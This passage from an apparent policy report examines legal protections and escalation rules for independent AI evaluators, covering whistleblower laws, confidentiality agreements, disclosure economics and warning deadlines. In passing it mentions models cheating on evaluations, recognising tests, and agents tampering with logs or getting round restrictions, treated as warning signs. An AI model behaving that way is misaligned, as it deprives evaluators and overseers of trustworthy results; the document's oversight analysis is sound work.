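| California's SB 53 | Probably not | Only with signs of a specific danger or a breach | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Probably not |
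| California's general whistleblower law | Yes, against her employer | Only if it breaks a law | Government agencies, managers | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Yes, against her employer | Only if the danger or breach comes from her employer's own activities | Public bodies, managers | Probably not |
| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | Apparently, against her employer | Only if it breaches the Act | Government agencies, managers | **Unsettled** |
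| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Yes, against her employer | **Unsettled** | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Not yet law |
| Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act | Yes, against her employer | **Unsettled** | Her employer, the developer and listed regulators, and others in limited cases | **Unsettled** |

None of these laws clearly protects her if all she can report is that she lacked evidence. She is more likely to be protected if she can point to a broken rule or signs of a particular danger.

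### The EU Directive and the AI Office's tool

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, has the widest coverage. It protects employees, contractors, volunteers and people who work for a contractor or supplier. They may report breaches at any organisation they have dealt with through their work, so an evaluator's employee can report the developer whose model she tests. The ban on retaliation covers more than employers, and it also protects the organisation she works for, so a developer could not lawfully cancel that organisation's contract to punish it for her report.

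The Directive's protection for reports of AI Act breaches was due to start on August 2, 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) explains that the person reporting doesn't need proof, only reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true when she reported it and that it might show a violation. She keeps the protection if she makes an honest and reasonable mistake.

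But the evaluator's report must concern a breach, which can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The AI Act does not require outside evaluation, and the Code of Practice, which does, is voluntary. Refusing a request for access is therefore not obviously a breach. She would have a stronger case if the developer had signed the Code and then told the AI Office that its evaluators had all the access they needed. The protection is four months old, and it is unclear how courts will treat such a case.

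The Code itself comes closer to covering her concern. Its signs of a healthy safety culture include a developer not retaliating against workers who tell authorities about systemic risks. But this is an example for developers to follow, and it does not give her a right she could enforce in court.

The Directive sets stricter conditions for going to the press or the public. She must already have told an authority and seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. Otherwise she needs reasonable grounds to believe one of the following:

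- the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest
- the authority would probably not deal with the breach effectively
- reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation.

The planned release of a dangerous model next week might count as an imminent danger, but an evaluator would need some evidence that the model was dangerous.

If someone suffers harm after making a protected report, courts must presume retaliation unless whoever caused the harm proves another reason. A contract cannot waive these rights. But many staff at the best-known evaluation organizations may be unable to use them. AIWI notes that protection from retaliation depends on having a contract governed by EU law, and METR is based in California, while Apollo Research began in London.

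Anyone in the world with a professional connection to a developer can nevertheless write to the AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people report anonymously, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as possible users. An evaluator's employees probably qualify too, since AIWI also lists suppliers.

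The tool accepts a wider range of reports than the Directive protects, including reports of activities that could endanger health or public trust but do not break the AI Act. The researcher could therefore report her concern about the refused access, but she might have no legal protection if the developer identified her. The AI Office promises that only three staff members will receive reports and that it will not pass on her identity without her consent.

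It also promises to confirm receipt within seven days and to report back on its investigation within three months, or six at most. A developer could release the model long before then. AIWI, which gave the AI Office limited advice on the channel, says the safeguards look promising but that it cannot verify them in practice.

Evaluators that want to complain as organisations can use a different channel, the AI Office's complaint tool, which is open to companies and other legal persons, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires complainants to identify themselves. An evaluator would first need to check its contract, and would have to expect the developer to find out about the complaint.

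### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, protects a "covered employee", defined as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This fairly describes the researcher's job, and the definition does not specify who must employ her. But other clauses imply that covered employees work for the developer, for example by requiring it to tell them about their rights. A legislative analysis also lists removing contractors from the whistleblower protections among the changes to the bill. A court would probably conclude that SB 53 does not cover an evaluator's staff.

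Even the developer's own safety staff are protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. It is hard for them to point to a specific danger when a test is unfinished.

For the people it covers, SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. Employees need only show that the report probably contributed to their dismissal, and the company must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Without such a rule, these disputes can be almost impossible to resolve. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right.

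SB 53 could help an evaluator indirectly. It requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees, give them monthly updates on any investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an engineer at the developer knew that managers had refused the evaluator's request for a bad reason, the engineer could report it through this channel, and the board would learn of it within three months.

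California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees of both evaluators and developers. It protects employees who tell a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a breach of law, and California courts have applied it to breaches by third parties. SB 53 leaves this protection in place and makes the largest developers liable for breaking their own published safety frameworks. So if a developer's framework promised evaluators access to the chain of thought but the developer withheld it, an evaluator's employee could report a breach. Without such a promise, withholding it would probably be legal.

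New York's RAISE Act appears to contain no whistleblower provisions. The state's general whistleblower law protects people, including individual contractors, who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a rule. But the danger must come from the employer's own activities. The researcher's complaint is about the developer, so the law probably doesn't cover it. It might if her employer had also created a danger, for instance by publishing a clean result it knew was misleading.

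Illinois's general whistleblower law has also covered such dangers since 2025, with a similar limit. From January 2027, SB 315's amendment could also protect an auditor's employee who reports that a developer withheld necessary material. But an evaluator who tests a model by invitation has no right of access under the Act.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill part of the gap for private evaluators in the United States. It covers reports of any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The danger does not have to come from the person's own employer, and a report based on a reasonable belief is covered even if the belief is mistaken.

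The standard is less demanding than it may sound. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used it for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe. Staff of CAISI, the US government's evaluator, therefore already have a form of protection that most private evaluators lack. But Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not protect people who report highly speculative fears, or who go to the media or a watchdog group.

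A researcher would have a good case under the bill if they had seen the model give parts of a dangerous recipe and had then been refused the means to check further, but a weak case if they had simply run out of time.

The bill defines an employer as whoever pays a person for their work, which works well for a contractor whom the developer hires directly. If the person works for an evaluator, the bill binds only the evaluator, even if the developer pays for the assessment. The developer could still refuse to let that person back in. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* rates the bill above SB 53 because it covers more people and more kinds of report. That rating is right for contractors, but neither the bill nor SB 53 would stop a developer from punishing an evaluator's employee.

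A person who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days. If they won, they would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists their amendment among hundreds that the Senate "ordered to lie on the table", meaning senators could take it up later. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding protection for contractors, but the original bill already covered independent contractors.

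A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. The House of Representatives moved no faster. Its committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Britain

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers employees and many contractors and agency workers. They may report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if it arises abroad or breaks no law. They must reasonably believe that the information tends to show the danger and that reporting it is in the public interest.

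The Act covers a danger only if it already exists or is likely to arise. In 2003 an appeal tribunal read "likely", in a related part of the Act, as more probable than not. On that reading, a researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at 3% could not honestly call it likely. She could argue instead that releasing a poorly tested model endangers people immediately, just as a car with untested brakes endangers its passengers before any crash. It is unsettled whether a tribunal would accept that argument.

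She could report to her own employer, or to the developer, because the problem is mainly the developer's responsibility. She could also go to a regulator on the government's official list, but it appears to include none for frontier AI, and UK AISI is not on it. She would have to meet stricter conditions to tell UK AISI or a newspaper. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably. She must also normally have raised the matter already, or fear retaliation or a cover-up, unless the failure is "exceptionally serious", as a real catastrophic risk presumably would be.

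If her employer dismissed her for a protected disclosure, a tribunal could award compensation with no upper limit. It could also order the employer to keep paying her until the hearing if she applied within seven days of the dismissal. She would usually have no claim against the developer. Staff of UK AISI are civil servants and face another limit, because a disclosure is not protected if making it is a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Act.

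### How confidentiality agreements affect these rights

Most of these laws override contracts that forbid protected reports, but often only contracts between a worker and an employer. An evaluator's employee may also have signed an agreement with the developer, or work under one that her employer signed.

Since 2016, US trade secrets law has given individual evaluators immunity from a developer's trade secret claims if they disclose information in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of law. The immunity does not explicitly cover claims for breach of contract, and it does not apply to reports of a danger that breaks no law.

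An unenforceable agreement can also silence people. Sayidali and colleagues cite a GAO report from March 2026, which found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting because employees do not know that courts would refuse to enforce them. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) gives the same effect as a reason for the federal bill. But the bill would only help people defend themselves after they had spoken, and would not punish a company for writing the agreement.

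The SEC's Rule 21F-17 makes it illegal for a company even to impose an agreement that impedes people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. The SEC brought a record number of these cases in the 2024 fiscal year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to adopt a similar rule for AI. SB 53 already forbids developers to make contracts with their own safety staff that impede reporting, so a federal rule would add the most if it also covered developers' contracts with evaluators.

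The SEC rule could already help an evaluator's employee occasionally. If a developer told investors that outside experts had thoroughly tested its model, and she knew the experts had been denied essential access, she might be able to report possible fraud. AIWI advises people to consult a lawyer before trying this.

### What a contract can add

Evaluators can use their own contracts to fill some of these gaps. Charnock and colleagues include legal protections among the terms that evaluators and developers should agree before an embedded assessment begins, and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions include protection from retaliation. A clause for individual staff could contain the following promises:

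- Nothing in the agreement prevents an individual from reporting a safety concern in confidence to a named authority.
- A concern can be a refusal of access that leaves a serious risk unresolved, even if no law has been broken.
- The developer will not sue the individual, ask for that person's removal or end the assessment because of the report.
- The individual can enforce these promises directly, although only the two organisations sign the contract.

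The evaluator would need to make matching promises in its employment contracts, since its own managers may want silence. It could also pay for independent legal advice, so a junior researcher would not have to work out alone which laws applied.

Contracts should also cover warnings that a developer's employees give to evaluators. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists outside evaluators among the people employees may safely report to. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with unapproved staff, so an engineer who quietly approached Apollo about a hidden problem could be exposed to the managers they were worried about. An exception for safety concerns would solve this, as long as Apollo still protected OpenAI's technical secrets.

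### Whether individuals should carry this burden

Even with good legal protection, a person who reports bears most of the loss. Under the federal bill, someone who earned $200,000 a year and spent 18 months out of work would receive $600,000 in doubled back pay, plus interest. Kokotajlo stood to lose more than three times that in equity. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the bill would treat taking back equity as retaliation, and suggest adding a sentence to ensure it does. Evaluators' staff may have little equity to lose, but they work in a small field where a few developers control access to the most important models.

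Anonymity offers evaluators limited protection when few people have the same access. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI, and METR's first pilot inside Anthropic used one person. A report based on something only those people had seen would identify its source, or nearly so, even if the AI Office never revealed a name.

Supporters can answer that nobody has to report, and that a dismissed researcher is better off with a legal claim than without one. Rewards could make up for more of what a whistleblower loses. The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold, whereas the AI Office offers no payment. But a reward usually depends on a penalty, and an inconclusive test rarely leads to one. These losses are therefore a good reason not to make individual reporting the main safeguard, but they don't justify denying people the right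 to report.

Another objection is that the researcher may not know all the relevant facts, such as that another evaluator saw the chain of thought or that the developer has agreed to delay the release. A mistaken report could cause a costly investigation and damage the trust that her employer depends on. Reporting inside the organisation first would catch many such mistakes. If she then reports to an authority, it can ask the developer for the missing facts, which she has no power to do. Her report only has to raise a serious question, and she would lose protection if she ignored an obvious answer, because protection requires reasonable belief.

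Finally, a report might spread trade secrets or instructions for causing harm. OnLabor describes balancing useful disclosures against companies' legitimate secrets as one of the main difficulties in writing these laws. To limit this risk, SB 53 and the US federal bill protect disclosures to government and inside the company, but not to the press. California also exempts the reports from public records requests. European and British law allow disclosure to the public only under stricter conditions.

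These limits hardly restrict a researcher whose test is inconclusive, because her report need not contain anything dangerous. She can tell an authority which model she was testing, what she asked to see, when the developer refused and which conclusion she could not reach. She does not need to include the model's weights, its outputs or a method for getting past its safeguards.

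## When an inconclusive result is enough to escalate, and how quickly

An evaluator who knows whom to tell must still decide whether an unfinished test is reason enough to tell them. People who leave the duty with the developer usually want some evidence of danger first. Supporters of escalation and of legal duties are more willing to treat missing evidence as a reason to report. These groups also disagree about whether the evaluator can wait weeks or only days for an answer.

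### The case on each side

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests never show the upper limit of what a model can do. If they are right, some doubt remains even when a test finds no dangerous capability, and an evaluator who escalated whenever any doubt remained would escalate after every test.

Company directors who heard a warning before every release might learn to approve the release anyway, much as nurses and doctors stopped noticing constant alarms from bedside monitors, or turned them down. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, cited estimates that 85% to 99% of these alarms needed no response from staff. The commission had received reports of 98 alarm-related accidents over three and a half years, and 80 of the patients had died.

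If missing evidence never justifies escalation, developers have a reason to withhold it. Suppose a company suspects that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. If it gives an evaluator full access, the evaluator will probably find the capability, and almost everyone agrees that such a finding should reach the board. If it refuses full access, the result is inconclusive and the board hears nothing. A company with a harmless model gains much less from refusing, so the rule would mainly protect companies that suspect their models are dangerous.

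A company may also avoid learning bad news. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely. Charnock and colleagues see a similar risk in one-off embedded assessments, which developers may be more willing to arrange when they expect good results.

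### What economists infer from silence

Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a seller knows more than a buyer. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can keep quiet, but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, a buyer who hears "at least six" should assume there are exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by withholding the exact number.

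Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but not misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than the full truth would. A rational buyer's opinions are right on average, so if none are too low, none can be too high either, and every report leads to the same opinion as full disclosure. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

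The same reasoning applies to access. Suppose five developers each know the chance that their own model is dangerous, and the figures are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. An evaluator with full access could confirm each figure. If all five refuse access, outsiders will assume the average, 3%, so the developers at 1% and 2% would look better if they granted it. Outsiders would then assume an average of 4% for the other three, so the developer at 3% would grant access as well, followed by the one at 4%. Only the developer at 5% would still refuse, and outsiders could infer its figure from the refusal.

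If boards and regulators reacted this way, they would rarely see a refusal, but they would have to know when one had happened. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can detect concealment. In AI testing, the evaluator is often the only outsider who can, so evaluators have a reason to report refusals even when they have no other sign of danger.

People are less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which some participants held private information and others had to guess it. The informed participants disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of withheld information unless they received repeated feedback, and the informed participants predicted this accurately on average. Catastrophes are too rare to give anyone repeated feedback, so a developer could reasonably expect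 some readers to overlook a refusal.

### When a refusal has an honest explanation

Grossman and Milgrom also assume that disclosure does not harm the discloser, but it can harm AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes intellectual property, competitive advantage and model security as legitimate reasons for limiting what companies share about training data. Some safety information is also sensitive. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, details of a company's monitoring systems could reveal specific vulnerabilities, though a general account of how it aligns its models usually will not.

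When developers with nothing to hide refuse access, all refusals become harder to interpret. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 models were dangerous. Suppose the developers of those 50 know about the danger and refuse access. The table shows how much an outsider can learn from a refusal, depending on how many developers of safe models also refuse.

| Safe models whose developers refuse | Total refusals | Chance that a refusal hides a dangerous model |
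|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100% |
| 95 of 950 (10%) | 145 | 34% |
| 475 of 950 (50%) | 525 | 9.5% |
| All 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

If every developer refuses, outsiders learn nothing from a refusal. A refusal is also weaker evidence if developers don't know whether their own models are dangerous, which may happen when a model can recognise that it is being tested.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) adds such honest reasons for silence to the theory. In its model, each company has a disclosure cost that investors cannot see. A company discloses only if its true value, minus that cost, is at least the price investors would pay if it stayed silent. Investors set that price at the average value of the companies that would stay silent. They can't tell whether a company is silent because disclosure is costly or because it has bad news, so some companies can conceal bad news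 by staying silent.

Companies can still disclose fully when disclosure does them some harm. If very bad outcomes are common enough, silent companies look so bad on average that the rest will accept moderate harm to distinguish themselves. This suggests that outsiders should judge silence harshly when the hidden fact could be a catastrophic risk. But this reasoning holds only if silence hurts the company. A developer whose customers and investors ignore catastrophic risk loses little by staying silent, unless a board or a regulator reacts.

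If a developer says it is withholding evidence because it fears leaks, an evaluator can test that explanation by offering a safer way to see the same evidence. In their paper on access, Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries, including on-site reading rooms, escorts and temporary accounts that expire automatically. A developer that is only worried about leaks should be able to accept an arrangement of this kind. If it rejects every option and won't explain why, its explanation becomes less convincing.

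### Weighing the chance of harm against the cost

An evaluator could compare the expected benefit of escalating with its cost. On a simple version of this rule, the evaluator should escalate if:

**chance of the loss × size of the loss × share of the loss that escalation would avert > cost of escalation**

The cost of escalating includes any delay to the model, the time spent investigating and the damage to the evaluator's relationship with the developer. Suppose a model with the dangerous capability will cause a $10 billion loss unless somebody acts, escalating to the board costs $50 million, and escalation would avert 20% of the loss on average. The chances below come from the earlier example, in which about 3.6% of the models that passed a shortened test were dangerous, compared with 0.5% of those that passed a thorough one.

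| Situation | Chance of the loss | Share averted | Expected benefit | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean result from the shortened test | 3.6% | 20% | About $71 million | Yes |
| Clean result from the thorough test | 0.5% | 20% | About $10 million | No |
| Shortened test, but frequent alarms have made the board less attentive | 3.6% | 10% | About $36 million | No |

(The benefits are calculated from the unrounded chances.) With a share of 20%, escalation is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above 2.5%. If frequent alarms halve the share, the chance has to be above 5%.

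Weak warnings can therefore do harm even if each one costs nothing to send. Suppose a board receives ten warnings like the first case in the table, with a combined expected benefit of $711 million. If evaluators also sent it 40 warnings like the second case, and the board became half as responsive, the expected benefit of all 50 would be about $565 million, and the public would be less safe than with the first ten alone.

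Under the rule, an evaluator can raise a concern without taking it to the board. Asking the developer's senior safety employee for two more weeks of testing might cost $1 million and avert only 5% of the loss. Even for the thorough test, the expected benefit of asking would be about $2.6 million. A small doubt can therefore justify asking that employee for more testing even when it doesn't justify writing to the board, which supports the tiered process that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

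### What the sum leaves out

Nobody knows most of these numbers. The 3.6% figure depends on assuming that 5% of all models are dangerous. If the true share were 2.5%, the chance after a shortened test would be about 1.8%, and the expected benefit of going to the board would fall to about $35 million. An evaluator could reverse the answer by changing a number that no test can check. Many dangerous models might never cause a disaster, either. If only one in ten did, the expected benefit under the 5% assumption would be $7 million.

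The size of the loss causes the opposite problem. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so $10 billion corresponds to fewer than 800 deaths. For a catastrophe that killed a million people, escalation would be worth $50 million if the chance were above about one in 50,000. No practical test could show that the chance was lower than that, so the rule would require escalation every time and the board would again hear constant alarms. For the largest risks, ranking concerns and sending the board the worst few may be more useful than setting a threshold.

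Comparing the total losses and benefits of a warning also ignores who bears the losses. The developer loses money from a delay, and the evaluator may lose access to the next model, while the people who would suffer from a catastrophe lose nothing from the warning. The comparison also treats a company's lost revenue as interchangeable with strangers' lives, which many people would reject.

Finally, the calculation covers only one model at a time. If a board always hears about unexplained refusals, developers have less reason to refuse in future. An escalation that didn't seem worthwhile for one model could be justified by its effect on later ones.

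### Five possible triggers

Evaluators are unlikely to agree on these probabilities, but they can check facts that affect them. The theory and the sum suggest five triggers.

| Trigger | Stronger reason to escalate | Weaker reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the missing evidence | It could change the conclusion about catastrophic risk | It would only make a supported conclusion more precise |
| Other warning signs | Cheating, a broken safeguard or a recent incident | Nothing unusual in the tests or records |
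| Closeness of release or internal use | Release within days, or staff already using the model | No plans to use the model |
| Irreversibility | Nobody can undo the release or the likely harm | The developer can withdraw the model before much harm occurs |
| Refusal without reasons | No explanation, and no interest in a safer alternative | A specific reason that the evaluator can check |

Harm is more likely when relevant evidence is missing or there are warning signs. The same is true when a refusal is unexplained, for the reasons Grossman and Milgrom give. If the release date is close, there is less time to act, and if the harm is irreversible, a later warning would prevent much less of the loss.

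An evaluator could escalate an inconclusive result only if the missing evidence is relevant and there is also either a warning sign or an unexplained refusal. The release date and the difficulty of undoing the harm would then determine how quickly and how high to escalate. Under this rule, an evaluator who ran out of time but saw nothing unusual and met no refusal would still publish the limits of the test but would not send the board a special warning.

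Under this rule, UK AISI would have escalated its doubts about GPT-5.5, because it could not verify that a broken safeguard had been fixed and the public would soon be using the model. METR would probably have escalated its doubts about GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model's cheating was a warning sign and left its abilities unclear. But METR and Redwood's inability to query the main model in the Hugging Face attack would not have been enough by itself to escalate, because OpenAI had a specific reason for it and was no longer using the model.

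Some warning signs can be agreed in advance. Charnock and colleagues suggest reassessing a model after events such as a large increase in capability, access to more tools, changes to monitoring or to agents' permissions, or evidence that a safeguard has failed. Any of these happening since the last evaluation would give an evaluator a definite reason to treat an old clean result as inconclusive. But outsiders often can't see such events and depend on the developer to report them.

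Developers could get around the last trigger by always giving a reason, such as "security". A reason should count only if the developer identifies the harm that access might cause and explains why a safer arrangement would not prevent it.

The irreversibility trigger is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can't recall the copies. A model that runs only on the developer's servers is easier to withdraw, but withdrawing it would not undo a cyberattack that had already happened.

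### Deadlines from software security

Security researchers who find a flaw in software also have to decide how long to wait before making it public. They usually tell the company privately and give it a fixed time to repair the flaw.

The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of CERT/CC, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, calls for making a flaw public 45 days after it is reported, whether or not a repair is ready. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw or the threat is especially serious, and later if the repair requires changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system. It passes reports to the affected companies as soon as practical, so only the public announcement is delayed. It considers 45 days a fairly tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help.

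Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given companies 90 days to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. Its *90+30 policy* gives users another 30 days to install the repair if the company meets that deadline. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets seven days instead of 90. Project Zero (2019) records extensions in only ten of 2,103 cases, and reports that one software company responded 40% faster over a seven-year period. The team is reporting on its own success, but its figures suggest that companies adapt to a deadline they can't negotiate away.

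AI is shortening these deadlines. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls the 90-day policy "clearly insufficient" because language models help attackers find flaws and turn a published fix into an attack almost immediately. Arghire (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* that Project Zero will allow 60 days from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces a cut from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that this change takes effect in 2027.

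AI evaluators could also adopt a policy that Project Zero is trialing, which is to publish a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). The notice names the company and product and gives the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. If its contract allowed, an AI evaluator could similarly announce that it had an unresolved question about a named model and say when it expected an answer.

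Even a short notice can reveal too much. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw when given only a rough idea of it. A notice that identified a weak safeguard could help attackers in the same way, but a notice that the evaluator had not seen a model's chain of thought would help them much less.

Software practice does not fit every AI problem. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that the existing system lacks precedents for many flaws specific to machine learning, and that coordination is especially hard when one flaw affects several AI systems. Software practice fits an inconclusive result even less well, because there may be no flaw to repair.

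### The duty to warn in Tarasoff

American law has a more urgent model for people who learn of a danger in confidence. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her that October.

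Her parents sued. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". It set no deadline, because reasonable care depends on how soon the violence might happen.

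The court accepted that therapists often can't predict violence reliably. It held that they need only use the skill their profession normally expects, and that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. The ruling supports evaluators who want to act before they are certain.

In other ways the comparison favours caution. Poddar had stated his intention, whereas an evaluator with an inconclusive result may have seen no threat at all. Tarasoff was also a specific person whom someone could warn. In 1980 the same court found no duty to warn about an offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. Usually, nobody could identify the victims of an AI catastrophe in advance either, so an evaluator would have to warn someone who could stop the danger, such as the board, instead of the possible victims.

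A duty to warn can also drive away the people it is meant to identify. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties to warn had increased homicides in US states by about 5%, perhaps because dangerous patients avoided therapy or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is only one statistical study, but developers could similarly avoid demanding evaluators.

### Counting back from the release

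Suppose a developer plans to release a model on March 26, 2027. On March 17, the developer refuses, without giving a reason, to show an evaluator evidence that could change the conclusion about catastrophic risk. The table shows when each software deadline would expire if it started on March 17.

| Deadline | Expires | Time from release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days, for flaws that attackers are already using | March 24 | 2 days before |
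| 30 days, Anthropic's for serious flaws | April 16 | 21 days after |
| 45 days, CERT/CC's | May 1 | 36 days after |
| 60 days, Project Zero's from February 2027 | May 16 | 51 days after |
| 90 days, Project Zero's previous limit | June 15 | 81 days after |

The longer deadlines suit software that people already use, because early publication could help attackers before the company has a fix. With an unreleased model, the developer can protect the public by waiting, and attackers learn nothing from a private warning to its board. Tarasoff is the better guide to private escalation before a release, because the duty depends on when the danger will arrive. The software deadlines are more useful for deciding when to publish the details of a jailbreak.

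In this example, the evaluator could write to the senior safety employee on March 17 and ask for an answer by March 19. If the answer was inadequate, the evaluator could write to the board's safety committee on March 22 and ask for a reply by March 24. That would leave two days to go to a government agency, if the contract or the law allowed that. The evaluator could limit the disruption by asking for a short postponement until it had seen the evidence.

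Such a tight schedule could lead to rushed judgements, and a developer could make it even tighter by refusing access at the last moment. Contracts could reduce both problems by requiring the evaluator to list missing evidence halfway through the test. In a two-week test, the developer would have a week to respond before the evaluator had to decide whether to escalate.

When employees already use a model, there is no release date to count back from. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that less dangerous abilities will reliably appear first and give developers time to prepare. The time allowed for escalating should therefore run from when the evaluator recognises that important evidence is missing. Without other warning signs, seven days, Project Zero's limit for flaws already under attack, would be a reasonable maximum for telling the board. If agents have also tampered with their logs or got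 round a restriction, the evaluator should tell the safety employee and the board the same day, and ask them to restrict the model while they look for an answer.

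## How funding, access and legal risk discourage escalation

An evaluator with good grounds to escalate may still stay silent, because the company it would be reporting usually decides whether it gets to test the next model. Supporters of a law requiring evaluators to report think it would relieve this pressure, since a developer could hardly blame an evaluator for obeying the law. People who would leave the duty with the developer expect such a law to backfire, because developers could stop inviting any evaluator bound to report them.

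### Losing the next invitation

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's conduct can invite a different evaluator next time without suing, disputing the findings or giving a reason. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes, and that METR's staff know this, whereas a company cannot opt out of oversight the law requires.

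Even evaluators who care only about public safety face this pressure. Suppose an evaluator thinks that escalating its doubts about one model has a 3% chance of preventing a serious accident. It also expects to run tests on ten more models from the same developer, each with a 2% chance of preventing one. If escalating carries a 20% risk of losing all ten tests, it would prevent 0.03 accidents on average but give up 0.04 (20% × 10 × 2%), so silence looks better for the public as well as for the evaluator.

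This reasoning is flawed because the evaluator will face the same choice with each of those ten models. If it never escalates, it will use its access to prevent only the accidents it can prevent by raising concerns informally with the developer.

A legal duty could change the calculation in either direction. If it made the developer more forgiving and cut the risk of exclusion from 20% to 5%, the expected loss would fall to 1 point and the evaluator should speak. But if the developer responded by inviting no evaluators, nobody outside the company would see its models.

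### Lawsuits and suspended accounts

An invited evaluator that reveals confidential evidence risks a claim for breach of contract. Even a weak claim can be expensive for a small organisation. Gyges says METR has about 35 employees and describes Anthropic as a trillion-dollar business.

In July 2023, the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical research on hate speech on the platform. The nonprofit spent eight months in court before a federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the nonprofit for its speech.

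Researchers who test a model without an invitation have no contract to protect them and often break the developer's terms of service by trying to get round its safeguards. The developer can suspend their accounts, which ends the research immediately. Shayne Longpre of MIT argues in the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* that these researchers are worth protecting because they are the most independent evaluators and bring a wide range of expertise, including in law and medicine.

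### False alarms and the hope that someone else will speak

Evaluators who raise a false alarm can lose their reputation for good judgement, while those who wrongly stay silent are seldom found out. In the earlier example, about 3.6% of the models that passed a shortened test were dangerous. An evaluator who warned that each might be dangerous would be warning about a safe model roughly 27 times out of 28. Successful warnings can look mistaken too, because no harm follows if the developer fixes the problem.

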